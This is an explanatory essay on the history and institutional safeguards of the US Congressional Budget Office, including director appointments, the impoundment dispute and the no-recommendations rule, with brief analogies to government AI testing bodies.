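# How the Congressional Budget Office Stayed Nonpartisan, and What a Government AI Testing Body Could Copy

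## What the Congressional Budget Office does and why Congress created it

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) tells the US Congress what its bills would cost and where the federal budget is heading. It is a legislative-branch agency with about 270 staff, mostly economists and policy analysts. CBO is best known for publishing cost estimates, which people in Washington call scores. A score estimates how a bill would change federal spending, revenue and deficits, usually over ten years. According to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), these estimates are advisory, and the House and Senate Budget Committees are responsible for enforcing budget rules.

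### The quarrel over withheld money

Under the US Constitution, no money leaves the Treasury without an appropriation, a law that provides it, so Congress has always held the formal power over spending. But for most of the twentieth century, the president held most of the information about the budget. A 1921 law required the president to send Congress a complete budget proposal every year and created a Bureau of the Budget to help. The bureau became the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in the early 1970s. Congress had no comparable office. According to CBO's short history of its founding, Congress could not set priorities across the whole budget or produce budget and economic figures independently of the executive branch.

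The way Congress worked made this worse. Allen Schick counted at least thirteen regular appropriation bills a year, plus dozens of other measures that committed money, in *The Congressional Budget Act of 1974 (P.L. 93-344)*, his 1975 history for Congress's research service. Congress took them up one at a time. For fiscal 1974, the House passed the first of its regular bills in April and the last in December. Members never voted on the total, so the deficit was whatever the separate decisions added up to.

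President Richard Nixon attacked this weakness on July 26, 1972, when he demanded that Congress cap spending at $250 billion for the fiscal year that had just begun. His own budget had proposed $246.3 billion about six months earlier. He now expected an overrun of as much as $7 billion, and later White House projections reached $261 billion. Nixon wanted to choose the cuts himself, and his officials refused to name them in advance. The House agreed to this, but the Senate did not. In October, the two chambers passed a law that set the ceiling but cancelled it one day after it took effect.

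President Nixon routinely signed spending bills and then refused to spend the money for programs in them that he opposed, the budget scholar Philip Joyce (2024) recounts in *The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act at 50*. When a president declines to spend funds that Congress has appropriated, the practice is called impoundment. Other presidents had done it before, and the administration cited precedents going back to Thomas Jefferson, who in 1803 left unspent $50,000 meant for fifteen gunboats. Ron de Lugo, who represented the Virgin Islands, argued in a House debate that Jefferson had saved money that a change in international conditions made unnecessary, while Nixon was killing programs he disagreed with. Teaching American History reproduces the exchange in *Debate on the Budget and Impoundment Control Act*.

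The administration did have a case. The National Constitution Center's *Can a president refuse to spend funds approved by Congress* quotes Joseph Sneed, a senior Justice Department official, who argued that a president's duty to execute the laws includes a duty to prevent waste. Roy Ash, the director of OMB, told senators that Congress had approved programs without considering total spending, which left only the president to hold it down: "Somebody had to do this job." Reformers in Congress more or less conceded that Congress had ignored the total. The same law that cancelled the ceiling had created a joint committee to study budget control, and in early 1973 the committee reported that the budget had run a deficit in all but seven years since 1931. It partly blamed the size of recent deficits on Congress's failure to make any overall decision about the budget.

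### Whose numbers

The two sides in the constitutional argument could not agree even on basic figures, such as how much money Nixon was withholding. OMB, which also helped decide what to withhold, reported $8.7 billion in February 1973, while a Library of Congress study put the amount at about $18 billion. Congress's auditor, then named the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined the gap in a letter to Senator Sam Ervin, *B-135564 July 26, 1973* (1973). OMB's figure left out $6 billion for waste treatment plants, expected withholding from the highway trust fund, and announced reductions at the labor, health and education departments.

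The $261 billion projection is harder to judge. On July 26, 1973, exactly a year after Nixon's demand, OMB announced that actual spending for the year had come to $246.6 billion, almost the same as the original budget had planned. The gap between the projection and actual spending suggests, but doesn't prove, that the White House inflated its forecast to win the vote, because the administration had spent much of that year holding spending down. Ash had testified that spending would reach $261 billion without restraint, $11 billion above the ceiling. Adding the whole $11 billion back to the actual total gives $257.6 billion, still more than $3 billion short of the forecast. But that calculation is rough, and it assumes that the restraint reduced spending by about as much as Ash described.

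When members of Congress had to vote in the autumn of 1972, they had no budget office of their own to check the projection. Schick traces the creation of CBO to this "dependence of Congress on executive agencies for essential budget information."

### What the 1974 Act set up

Nixon signed the *Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974* on July 12, 1974, even though it took power from the presidency. According to Joyce, he signed it because he was at his weakest. He resigned over the Watergate scandal a month later. He would also have had trouble stopping the bill, because the House had passed its version by 386 votes to 23.

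The Act restricted impoundment by requiring a president who wanted to cancel spending to ask Congress, and to release the money if Congress did not agree within 45 days. The Act also created a Budget Committee in each chamber to draft a yearly budget resolution, which sets overall targets for spending, revenue and debt. It created CBO to supply the figures, with the two committees as its first clients and its overseers.

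The House and Senate bargained over the shape of the new office. The joint committee first proposed a small staff that would serve only the Budget Committees. Its director would have needed approval from both chairmen to hire anyone, and from one of them to request data from a government department. The House loosened these limits a little. The Senate wanted a separate office that would help all of Congress and do real policy analysis. In a passage that Joyce quotes, Robert Reischauer, who helped set up CBO and later ran it, compared the House's idea to a manhole. Someone would drop a bill in, there would be grinding noises, and twenty minutes later a piece of paper would come up with the cost on it.

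The separate office won at least partly because of a dispute about committee staffing. The House had planned for a shared committee staff, but senators in the final negotiation indicated that their Budget Committee would have its own staff regardless. By Schick's account, the House then had to accept a separate agency. People now treat CBO's distance from the committees as a foundation of its credibility.

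Congress also required executive departments to give CBO's director any available material the director determines to be necessary, unless disclosure would break the law. The director doesn't need a committee's permission to ask. This provision got less attention, but it matters a good deal when comparing CBO with other bodies. Schick expected OMB to keep withholding the budget requests that agencies send it, citing a clause in the 1921 law, and Congress had dropped a provision that would have waived that clause. Still, CBO began with a legal claim to data held by the executive branch, whose figures it would check.

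CBO began on February 24, 1975, when House and Senate leaders appointed the economist Alice Rivlin, the Senate's candidate, as its first director. The Speaker of the House swore her in the next day. According to CBO, she then went back with Reischauer and two assistants to the one room they shared in a Senate office building, and they started writing job descriptions. Rivlin insisted from the start that the office never tell Congress what to do.

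In 2024, Joyce called CBO arguably the most successful of the Act's reforms and judged that the law had effectively controlled impoundment. The limit on impoundment has since proved easier to challenge than it looked. The Washington Examiner's *Inside the esoteric constitutional dispute that could completely transform the federal government* describes how President Donald Trump, after returning to office, revived the argument of 1973 by freezing nearly all foreign aid and, briefly, all federal grants and loans. CBO has continued to publish its numbers.

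### What CBO produces

Most of CBO's published work falls under four headings.

- The budget outlook comes out each winter, usually with an update in the summer. It projects spending, revenue, deficits and debt for ten years on the assumption that current laws generally stay in place. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) put the deficit at $1.9 trillion for 2026, growing to $3.1 trillion in 2036.
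- Cost estimates are a legal duty for nearly every bill that a full committee approves. The exception is appropriation bills, whose effects CBO works out for the Appropriations Committees without a written estimate. CBO typically publishes about a thousand cost estimates a year, and its analysts also answer thousands of informal requests, many of them while members are still drafting.
- The analysis of the president's budget, usually in the spring, puts the president's proposals through CBO's own economic forecast and methods. This is the product that most directly answers the complaint of 1972, since it gives Congress a second figure for the same plan.
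- Policy reports go into a program or a tax rule in depth, mostly at the request of committee leaders from either party. They often set out options with their costs and drawbacks, and they recommend none of them.

The office's smaller products include a monthly review of spending and revenue, 30-year projections, and running tallies that let the committees compare their bills with the budget resolution.

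### The basic terms in one example

Suppose that a bill creates a job-training program that spends $10 billion a year, and that the new program replaces an older one costing $4 billion a year. To score the bill, CBO needs a baseline, which is the projection of the budget against which it measures a bill's effect. The baseline already contains the old program, at $40 billion over ten years. With the bill, the government would spend $100 billion instead. The cost estimate is the difference, $60 billion. (By convention it leaves out the interest on any extra borrowing.)

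Now suppose the president likes the bill, and OMB expects fewer people to sign up for the training than CBO does. OMB estimates that the new program will cost $7 billion a year, which makes the net cost $30 billion, half of CBO's figure. The two estimates could both be honest, because the offices made different guesses about enrolment. Before 1975, Congress would often have seen only the president's guess.

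If the bill also extends an expiring tax credit worth $2 billion a year for another ten years, the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) estimates that part instead of CBO. JCT is a congressional committee whose nonpartisan staff estimate the revenue effects of tax bills, and CBO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the law requires CBO to use JCT's estimates. The choice of baseline changes how much the extension appears to cost, but not how much money the Treasury collects. A current-law baseline assumes that laws take effect and expire as written, so extending the credit costs $20 billion and the score of the whole bill rises from $60 billion to $80 billion. A current-policy baseline assumes that expiring policies continue, so the extension appears to cost nothing and the score stays at $60 billion.

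CBO's baseline generally follows current law. Congress has often written tax cuts with expiry dates that few people expected it to honor, and Joyce points out that the baseline has at times understated future deficits as a result. People therefore have reason to fight over which baseline is used and who chooses it.

### The same problem in AI testing

An AI testing body is a government unit that measures what advanced AI models can do and how they behave, often before release. Britain has the UK AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026), which is part of the Commerce Department. If testers found that a model due for release next month could break into well-defended computer networks, the developer could miss its launch date, and an administration that had been praising the developer could be embarrassed. Both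 may have ways to respond, because the government influences the testing body's budget and leadership, and the developer may be able to refuse access to its next model. Similarly, the members of Congress whose bills CBO scores also fund it and choose its director. But CBO has a legal right to much of the data it needs, and Congress created it to check the executive branch, whereas CAISI is part of that branch.

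Both CBO and a government AI testing body need to protect candid findings, meaning results reported as the analysts reached them, even when they are unwelcome to those who fund, appoint or supply the body. CBO has an unusually long record of doing this, with several possible explanations. Brookings' *The Congressional Budget Office at middle age* credits skilled hiring, the refusal to make recommendations, a readiness to criticize presidents of the director's own party, and a realization in Congress that a credible office served its interests. CBO itself emphasizes publishing its methods and checking its past errors, and the way Congress appoints the director may also have helped. It is hard to know how much each mattered, since they have mostly operated together and an office that survives tends to get credit for everything it did. The useful evidence comes from times when a president or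 a congressional majority badly wanted a different number, and from what happened to similar bodies that lacked one or more of these protections. Which of these arrangements protected CBO's findings, and which of those could a government AI testing body adopt, given the law and the state of such bodies in late 2026?

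## How the director is appointed and removed

Section 601(a) of Title 2 of the U.S. Code sets out the rules for CBO's director in roughly three hundred words. They protect the director less than the office's reputation suggests, since either chamber of Congress can dismiss the director at any time without giving a reason. The rules do much more to keep the president out of the director's appointment and removal, and that has probably mattered more than job security.

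### What the statute provides

The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate appoint the director together. (The president pro tempore is by custom the longest-serving senator of the majority party, and the post is largely ceremonial.) The two leaders must consider recommendations from both chambers' Budget Committees but don't have to follow them. The statute calls for no confirmation vote, and the president of the United States cannot nominate or veto a candidate.

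The leaders must choose the director "without regard to political affiliation" and only for fitness to do the job. But the statute doesn't define fitness, and nobody is responsible for enforcing the test. Two party leaders apply it to candidates recommended by their own committee chairs, so it is a weak legal constraint. The same wording also governs the hiring of staff, where it may do more good. The director alone hires them and sets their pay, so a Speaker who wanted friendlier estimates could help choose a friendlier director but couldn't pick the analysts who prepare the numbers.

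The director's term lasts four years and ends on January 3 of the year before a presidential election. A new Congress begins around the same time, two months after the midterm elections, so the newly elected majorities usually get to choose the next director. A director who fills a vacancy serves only the rest of the term, which keeps the schedule fixed. A director whose term has ended can stay until a successor is chosen.

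The director also picks a deputy, who takes over during any vacancy. Only the director can dismiss the deputy early.

Either chamber of Congress can remove the director by passing a resolution, without the consent of the other chamber or the president. The House needs only a simple majority. In the Senate, the minority could probably hold up the resolution by refusing to end debate, which would make removal harder there than in the House.

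When different parties control the House and Senate, the House could dismiss the director over an estimate it dislikes, but the estimate would probably stay the same. The director's deputy would take over, and the House couldn't name a replacement without the Senate's president pro tempore, who would belong to the other party and might be content with the deputy. It is unclear whether the House could also use the removal clause against a deputy who is acting as director.

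When one party controls both chambers, this protection disappears. The party could dismiss a director in the morning and appoint another in the afternoon.

### What custom adds

The two Budget Committees take turns recommending a candidate, and the Speaker and president pro tempore accept the recommendation. Neither practice is in the statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Budget Office*, a report on the director's appointment and tenure, bases its description of both on press accounts and warns that people may disagree about how they should work in future. In the accounts it cites, Senate Budget Chairman Pete Domenici recommended Dan Crippen in 1999, and House Budget Chairman Jim Nussle recommended Douglas Holtz-Eakin in 2003.

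Taking turns gives each chamber's chairman a reason to accept the other chamber's candidate and to avoid insisting on a partisan candidate, because the other chairman can respond in kind next time. This is an inference about motives, and the record is short enough that other explanations would fit it too.

### Fourteen appointments

Ten people have led CBO since 1975. The table lists the years they were appointed and the party that controlled each chamber at the time.

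| Year | Director | House | Senate | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Alice Rivlin | Democratic | Democratic | Federal health, education and welfare department; Brookings |
| 1979 | Rivlin again | Democratic | Democratic | |
| 1983 | Rudolph Penner | Democratic | Republican | OMB under President Ford |
| 1989 | Robert Reischauer | Democratic | Democratic | CBO deputy director; Urban Institute |
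| 1991 | Reischauer again | Democratic | Democratic | |
| 1995 | June O'Neill | Republican | Republican | Baruch College; American Enterprise Institute |
| 1999 | Dan Crippen | Republican | Republican | Adviser to President Reagan |
| 2003 | Douglas Holtz-Eakin | Republican | Republican | White House economist under George W. Bush |
| 2007 | Peter Orszag | Democratic | Democratic | White House economic adviser under Clinton; Brookings |
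| 2009 | Douglas Elmendorf | Democratic | Democratic | White House and Treasury economist under Clinton |
| 2011 | Elmendorf again | Republican | Democratic | |
| 2015 | Keith Hall | Republican | Republican | White House economist under George W. Bush; Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2019 | Phillip Swagel | Democratic | Republican | Treasury official under George W. Bush |
| 2023 | Swagel again | Republican | Democratic | |

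Political affiliation has played a part. In 1987, 1995, 2007 and 2015, a director's term began just after one party had gained control of both chambers, and each time the next permanent director came from that party's side. Still, nearly all of the ten directors were respected economists, and leaders of the other party have repeatedly agreed to the choice. Democratic Speakers joined in appointing Penner and Swagel, who had both worked for Republican presidents. Republican Speaker John Boehner joined in reappointing Elmendorf in 2011, two years after Democrats had chosen him.

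The first appointment was one of the hardest. It took seven months after the 1974 Act passed, because the chambers wanted different people and neither could overrule the other. Edmund Muskie led the senators who backed Rivlin. Al Ullman, who chaired the House Budget Committee, preferred Sam Hughes, a senior GAO official who had worked in the president's budget bureau.

A scandal led to Rivlin's appointment, and she liked to say afterwards that she owed the job to Fanne Foxe, a stripper. In October 1974, police stopped a car carrying Foxe and Wilbur Mills, the chairman of the House tax-writing committee, and Foxe jumped out of the car and into the Tidal Basin in Washington. Mills lost his chairmanship, Ullman left the Budget Committee to replace him, and the new Budget chairman, Brock Adams, accepted Rivlin.

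Joint appointment can therefore stall for as long as neither side gives way. The longest gap began on April 28, 1987, when Penner left about four months after his term ended. Two acting directors, Edward Gramlich and then James Blum, ran CBO until Reischauer took over on March 6, 1989. Democrats controlled both chambers throughout, so a standoff between the parties can't have caused the delay. CBO kept publishing under both men, which is some evidence that it can operate for a long time without a permanent director. According to the Congressional Research Service, acting directors had led CBO for a total of about three years by 2019.

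Elmendorf's replacement in 2015 was a more direct test of whether a majority can change CBO's estimates by changing the director. Republicans had just won the Senate, giving them control of both chambers, and Elmendorf's term was ending. Some conservatives blamed CBO for its estimates of President Barack Obama's health law and wanted a new director. Gregory Mankiw, who had been George W. Bush's chief economic adviser, urged the party to keep Elmendorf. Elmendorf stayed three months after his term ended, and then Hall took over.

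Two years after Republicans picked Hall, CBO published estimates of their health bills that infuriated them. Hall was reportedly interested in a second term, but Senate Budget Chairman Mike Enzi, a Republican, "opted to go in a different direction," as Roll Call (2019) put it. It is unclear whether the health estimates were the reason. Enzi chose Swagel, and John Yarmuth, the Democrat who chaired the House Budget Committee, publicly welcomed him, according to Roll Call's *Swagel officially chosen for CBO director, replacing Hall* (2019).

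A similar hint comes from 1998, when Congress Daily reported that O'Neill, the Republicans' choice in 1995, would forgo a second term "amid criticism." Declining to reappoint a director is the penalty Congress can easily use, because it requires no resolution or public accusation. A director who badly wants a second term therefore has a reason to avoid upsetting whoever will be in charge when the first one ends. This incentive is probably modest, because most directors have had good careers to return to and only four of the ten have been reappointed, but a longer, single term would remove it.

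Swagel's first term expired on January 3, 2023, and he stayed on for almost seven months until Speaker Kevin McCarthy, a Republican, and President Pro Tempore Patty Murray, a Democrat, reappointed him. They acted on a joint recommendation from the two Budget chairmen, Republican Jodey Arrington and Democrat Sheldon Whitehouse. In the House Budget Committee's *Phillip Swagel Reappointed as Director of Congressional Budget Office* (2023), Arrington praised Swagel's objectivity and Whitehouse called him "a fair arbiter." Arrington also said he hoped Swagel would help sound the alarm about debt, and Whitehouse said he hoped for more work on the costs of climate change.

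Swagel's second term ends on January 3, 2027, just as Democrats take control of both chambers. As of early December 2026, there was no public news of a successor. The pattern since 1987 suggests Democrats will pick somebody of their own, but they could also reappoint Swagel, and he can legally remain in office while they decide. It isn't clear which committee's turn it is to lead the selection, since the Senate committee led in 2019 and the two chairmen acted together in 2023.

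### What protects a director in the middle of a term

Neither the House nor the Senate has used its power to dismiss a CBO director. A push to oust Rivlin in 1981 failed, and every director since has either resigned or left at the end of a term.

This record is less impressive than it sounds, because Congress has seldom needed the power to remove a director. Terms end right after midterm elections, so a party that wins both chambers in a midterm can often wait a few weeks and choose someone new. The more useful cases are those where a party gained both chambers in a presidential election and the director had two years left to serve. In January 2021, Democrats inherited Swagel, whom a Republican chairman had chosen, and left him in place. Republicans also kept him in 2025, after Democrats had shared in reappointing him, even while many Republicans were attacking his office's estimates of their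 tax bill.

The law didn't require this restraint. Either party, when it controlled both chambers, could have replaced Swagel with a simple majority in the House and the signatures of two of its own leaders. The four-year term is, in effect, a convention that majorities have so far respected. They may respect it because dismissing a director would be embarrassing, or because they expect to be in the minority again and will want credible estimates when they are. Both explanations depend on Congress finding the office useful, which an appointment clause can't guarantee.

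The president's exclusion, by contrast, doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill. A president who dislikes a score can complain about it and press allies in Congress, but can't fire the director, install an acting one or hold the post open. Two other federal posts help show how much this matters, because each gives its holder something that CBO's director lacks but also gives the president a role.

| Post | Who appoints | Term | Who can dismiss |
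|---|---|---|---|
| Director of CBO | Speaker and president pro tempore | Four years, renewable | Either chamber, for any reason |
| Comptroller general, who heads GAO | President, with Senate confirmation | Fifteen years, not renewable | Congress, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for specific causes |
| Commissioner of Labor Statistics | President, with Senate confirmation | Four years, renewable | President |

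### The comptroller general and the Ueland nomination

On paper, the comptroller general has much stronger protection than the CBO director. The comptroller general serves a single 15-year term, which is longer than any president can serve and leaves no reappointment to seek. Congress can remove the comptroller general only for a reason such as neglect of duty or malfeasance. The job requires this protection because GAO still rules on whether presidents have illegally withheld money, and the comptroller general can sue to make them release it. A 2025 Supreme Court ruling suggested that GAO may be the only party able to bring such a case, according to *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* (Rosenberg, 2026).

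The weak point in how the GAO chief is chosen is the president's power to nominate. Congress tried to limit that power with a 1980 law that sets up a commission whenever the post falls vacant. Its ten members are the leaders of both parties in both chambers and the senior members of two oversight committees (Krawzak, 2026, *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*). The commission must recommend at least three people to the president.

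The commission has worked slowly and often without agreement. In 1981 it voted to recommend eight candidates, and President Ronald Reagan nominated one of them, Charles Bowsher. When Bowsher's term ended in 1996, the members deliberated for months and then split, and each party sent President Bill Clinton its own list. David Walker was on both lists and on a third that Clinton had, and the Senate confirmed him more than two years after Bowsher had left. After Walker resigned in 2008, the commission interviewed some 20 candidates over two years and split again. Gene Dodaro, who had been running GAO in the meantime, eventually got the job. Each time, though, the process ended with someone both parties could support.

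Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown took over as acting comptroller general. Under her, GAO repeatedly found that the Trump administration had broken the impoundment law. In September 2026 it ruled against the cancellation of $810 million through a pocket rescission. In a pocket rescission, the president asks Congress to cancel funds so late in the fiscal year that they expire before Congress has to act. Russell Vought, the director of OMB, replied that GAO had become "hyper partisan."

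Republicans lost control of Congress in the November elections and had until January to fill the post. On November 11, Republican staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee asked some Democratic offices to suggest candidates by 8 a.m. the next day. The commission never met. On November 16, President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, one of Vought's deputies at OMB. Krawzak (2026), in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*, called it unprecedented to nominate a top OMB official to lead GAO.

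The committee's chairman, Rand Paul, argued that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months. He also pointed out that the parties had sent separate lists the last time, though they did so after interviewing candidates together for two years. Ueland has relevant experience, including four years as Republican staff director of the Senate Budget Committee. At his hearing on November 19, he said he wouldn't be a White House "lackey" (FedScoop, *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*, 2026). But he would be judging the legality of decisions by the office he had just left. If the Senate confirmed him in December, his term would run until the end of 2041, almost thirteen years after Trump's ends.

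The committee approved Ueland by 8 votes to 7 on party lines, according to the legal commentator Harry Litman (2026). Since then, one retiring Republican senator, Thom Tillis, has held up the nomination. Senate leaders had planned to confirm a batch of nominees in a single vote, and Tillis refused to let them include Ueland, as Heckman (2026) reported in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*. Tillis called Ueland honorable but doubted that he could resist pressure from the people who had put him there. "I think we need somebody more independent for that office to have credibility," he said, as quoted by Boggioni in *Trump GOP foe throws up major roadblock to key presidential appointee*. On December 2, Tillis blamed the problem on the way the White House had bypassed Congress, according to Political Wire's *Thom Tillis Confirms He’ll Keep Blocking Nominee* (2026).

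On December 4, Raw Story's *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush* (2026) reported that Tillis had again refused to fast-track the nomination and had called the process a "tactical nuclear weapon" on Senate norms. Republican leaders could still give Ueland a separate vote, but it would take scarce floor time and might fail, since John Curtis of Utah has also expressed concern. If they run out of time, Trump will still choose the nominee, but Democrats will control the Senate. *Trump's pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress* (Heckman, 2026) reports that their leader, Chuck Schumer, has promised a "bipartisan process."

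A majority ignored the bipartisan stage of GAO's appointment process, which is required by statute, but not CBO's practice of taking turns, which is only a habit. Writing a consultation into law evidently does little if a president can nominate someone without it. GAO's long term also made things worse, because parties have more reason to fight hard over a post that lasts fifteen years and is hard to take back. A party that loses out on CBO's director gets another chance in four years at most.

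### The Commissioner of Labor Statistics

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, part of the Labor Department, produces the monthly figures on jobs and unemployment. On August 1, 2025, it reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. The bureau routinely revises its figures because many employers answer its survey late, but these revisions were unusually large. President Trump called the numbers rigged without offering evidence and fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, within hours.

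McEntarfer had most of the formal protections people tend to recommend for such posts. She was a career government economist, the Senate had confirmed her by 86 votes to 8, and she was about a year and a half into a four-year term. But by law a commissioner serves four years "unless sooner removed," and the president removed her. William Beach, who had held the post in Trump's first term, called the firing "totally groundless." He pointed out that the commissioner doesn't see the jobs figures until the staff have finished them.

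Beach's point also means that a president can gain only so much by firing the commissioner. McEntarfer's deputy, a career official, took over, and the next monthly report was worse, with only 22,000 jobs added in August. Trump's first choice to replace her, the Heritage Foundation economist E.J. Antoni, drew criticism from economists of both parties, and the White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September. There is no good evidence that the firing changed a published number, but it gave people who use the numbers a new reason to question them and made the job riskier for any future commissioner who has to report weak job growth.

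That same summer, the White House also attacked CBO over its estimates of the president's tax bill, but Swagel kept his job. His legal protection was hardly better than McEntarfer's, and the president's party controlled both chambers of Congress, either of which could dismiss him. But the president could fire McEntarfer with an order, while removing Swagel would have required a majority of the House or Senate to vote for it in public.

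## The rule against policy recommendations

CBO's analysts estimate what a policy would cost and compare it with alternatives, but they don't recommend one to Congress. In her *Testimony on oversight of the Congressional Budget Office* (2018), Alice Rivlin called this rule her most important contribution to the office's nonpartisan credibility. The director has good reason not to take sides in the fights that CBO's numbers affect, because either chamber can dismiss the director at any time.

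### Where the rule comes from

No statute requires CBO to avoid policy recommendations. The U.S. Code section that lists its tasks, *Duties and functions*, mainly requires the office to provide information. It also requires a yearly report on national budget priorities, which must cover alternative ways of dividing up the money and how these would "meet major national needs." A different director could have read that as an invitation to recommend the best alternative.

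In a 2015 speech, Brookings' *40th Anniversary of the Congressional Budget Office*, Rivlin recalled that the 1974 Act contained few words about CBO and had almost no legislative history, so she and her colleagues made up the rules as they went. By her account, she decided early that CBO would make no recommendations.

Congress backed her up in December 1975, less than ten months after CBO opened, when the House and Senate negotiators on its first appropriation told the office to take no position on any policy issue. "Debate over public policy must be conducted by elected officials," they wrote, in a passage quoted in CBO's *A Profile of the Congressional Budget Office* (1990). Rivlin had asked for 259 staff positions and got 193, partly because the appropriators thought she wanted too many people for policy analysis.

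It is hard to tell how much of the rule was Rivlin's idea and how much came from the people who controlled her budget. Her clearest early statement of it that CBO has republished, that the office "does not take a position for or against" proposals, dates from May 1976, after they gave the instruction. Rivlin wanted the rule, and they would have punished her for breaking it, so both probably mattered. The instruction was attached to one year's money, so it doesn't bind CBO today. The rule is now a norm, and a director could drop it without breaking the statute on CBO's duties.

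CBO director Phillip Swagel restated the rule against policy recommendations for the agency's fiftieth anniversary in February 2025, in a post that also appears on the Criminal Law Library Blog as *Celebrating 50 Years of Congressional Budget Office*. In Statecraft's *How to Forecast the American Budget*, another director, who had also worked in the White House twice, said that people at the Office of Management and Budget are there to carry out the president's agenda, while CBO "is not trying to get something done."

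The rule has exceptions. CBO has advised Congress on how to budget, as opposed to what to spend money on. By 1990 it had endorsed planning several years ahead and favored a single budget over one that splits off Social Security. It had also recommended recording federal loans by their expected subsidy cost instead of by the cash paid and received. CBO admitted these subjects could be controversial, but thought people usually regarded its advice on them as politically neutral.

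GAO makes policy recommendations to Congress, and in 1990 California's Legislative Analyst, whose job resembles CBO's, routinely took positions too. So a budget office can apparently survive without the rule. CBO suggested that GAO's size and the comptroller general's long tenure might protect GAO from pressure, and argued that Congress's budget process was too political for CBO to act like the California office. The point about tenure is plausible because CBO's director is much easier to dismiss, but California's budgets are political too, which makes CBO's other argument harder to accept.

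### An option from the 2024 volume

CBO's collections of options for reducing the deficit show how the rule works. CBO prepared the first one in 1980 at the request of the House Budget Committee, and by 1990 the series was its most widely distributed publication. *Options for Reducing the Deficit* (2024) contains 76 options from bills, presidents' budgets, congressional offices, federal agencies and the private sector. CBO groups them by type of spending or tax and doesn't rank them. It says that including an option implies neither approval nor disapproval.

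The fourth option would cap federal spending on Medicaid, the joint federal and state health program for people with low incomes. Federal payments now rise automatically when a state spends more. A cap could apply to a state's total or to the amount per person enrolled, and it could grow with consumer prices or one percentage point faster. CBO estimated how much each version would reduce deficits from 2025 to 2034.

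| Type of cap | Grows with consumer prices | Grows one point faster |
|---|---|---|
| On each state's total | $742 billion | $459 billion |
| On spending per enrollee | $893 billion | $588 billion |

CBO then explains that it expects states to pay health care providers less, cut some optional services and reduce enrollment. It also expects about half of the people who would no longer enroll in Medicaid to get other federally subsidized insurance, which would offset part of the savings.

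The entry gives no figure for how many people would leave Medicaid, and no information about what would happen to the other half or to anyone's health. It also gives no arguments for or against the caps. Older volumes did better on this. In the 2019 to 2028 edition of CBO's *Options for Reducing the Deficit*, each entry summarized the arguments on both sides.

Two editions later, the format had changed. CBO's *Options for Reducing the Deficit, 2023 to 2032* (2022) discussed 17 large options in detail and left 59 smaller ones to a second volume. The 2024 entry on Medicaid caps links to the 2022 discussion, but the entry on crop insurance links only to a 2017 report. The crop insurance option would save $47 billion, mostly by cutting the government's share of farmers' premiums from about 60 percent to 40 percent. Without the arguments, a hurried reader will take away little more than the savings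 figure.

CBO makes no policy recommendations, but other groups can add arguments for and against a policy to its analysis. For a budgeting exercise, the Concord Coalition (2025), which campaigns for lower deficits, took most of the descriptions and estimates from CBO and printed them with arguments labeled "Proponent" and "Opponent."

### Why the rule should protect the office

CBO could publish this sentence: *Capping federal Medicaid spending per enrollee, with the cap growing at the rate of consumer prices, would reduce deficits by $893 billion over ten years.* It could not publish this one: *Congress should cap federal Medicaid spending per enrollee.* (An AI testing body would face a similar choice between reporting what a model can do and advising whether to release it.)

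A critic can reject the second sentence just by preferring a different policy, but to reject the first they have to dispute the number, perhaps by arguing that states would find more money of their own than CBO expects.

Both parties can also use the first sentence. A Republican who wants the caps can quote the savings, and a Democrat who opposes them can quote the passage in the same entry about states reducing enrollment. The center-right American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO's 2024 Budget Options Report* treats the volume as a source of spending cuts and of ways to pay for extending tax cuts. A liberal group could cite the chapter on revenue, where CBO estimates that raising the corporate tax rate by one percentage point would reduce deficits by $136 billion.

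The rule also keeps CBO from having to score its own advice. If CBO had recommended the caps in 2024 and a committee had then approved a bill to create them, a small estimate of the savings would have embarrassed the agency and a large one would have looked self-serving.

The main evidence that the rule works in practice is the testimony of people who ran CBO. At the 2015 anniversary event, Rivlin said the rule had let her and her successors defend the office for forty years against lawmakers upset by a score, according to Government Executive's *How the Congressional Budget Office Won Over Lawmakers*. Directors know which accusations they had to answer, but they also have an interest in crediting their own restraint. CBO has never operated for long without the rule, so there is no earlier period to compare. Rivlin herself didn't think the rule guaranteed survival. She pointed to the Office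 of Technology Assessment, Congress's former science advisory office, which no longer exists even though it also avoided recommendations.

People still accuse CBO of bias despite the rule, but the rule pushes them toward arguing about numbers. Philip Joyce, who worked at CBO in the 1990s, described one such accusation in Brookings' *The Congressional Budget Office at 40* (2015). Estimates for big bills often come close to their sponsors' target, as happened with President Obama's health law, and critics infer that CBO colluded with the sponsors. Joyce replied that committees see early estimates and rewrite the bill until it meets the target. He added that others complain that CBO's estimates are too high, as they did with President Clinton's health plan.

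### Choosing what to measure

Joyce's reply is convincing about bias, but it exposes a weakness in the rule. If sponsors rewrite a bill to reach a number, the choice of what that number measures has shaped the bill, even though nobody at CBO recommended anything.

June O'Neill, who ran CBO from 1995 to 1999, gave an example at the 2015 event when someone asked the directors about mistakes. Congress had wanted to know the cost of missile defense, which President Reagan had promoted as the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). There was no specific bill to score, so CBO estimated a low, a middle and a high option. Opponents seized on the high number, and Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, complained that "CBO killed SDI." CBO had taken no position on missile defense, but it had decided how expensive the high option would be.

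Critics also complain more broadly that CBO's estimates make cost outweigh everything else. Joyce agrees that cost estimates give Congress little information about benefits. In his best example, a health program that helps people live longer may also raise federal spending, because they receive government-funded care for more years. He argues that Obama's health law would have looked different if Congress had worried less about its federal cost.

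Joyce also thinks CBO shares another kind of bias with OMB, which is that budget offices demand more proof than a policy's proponents would like. This is sensible when many people are promising benefits at no cost, but it probably works against programs whose real benefits are hard to demonstrate in advance.

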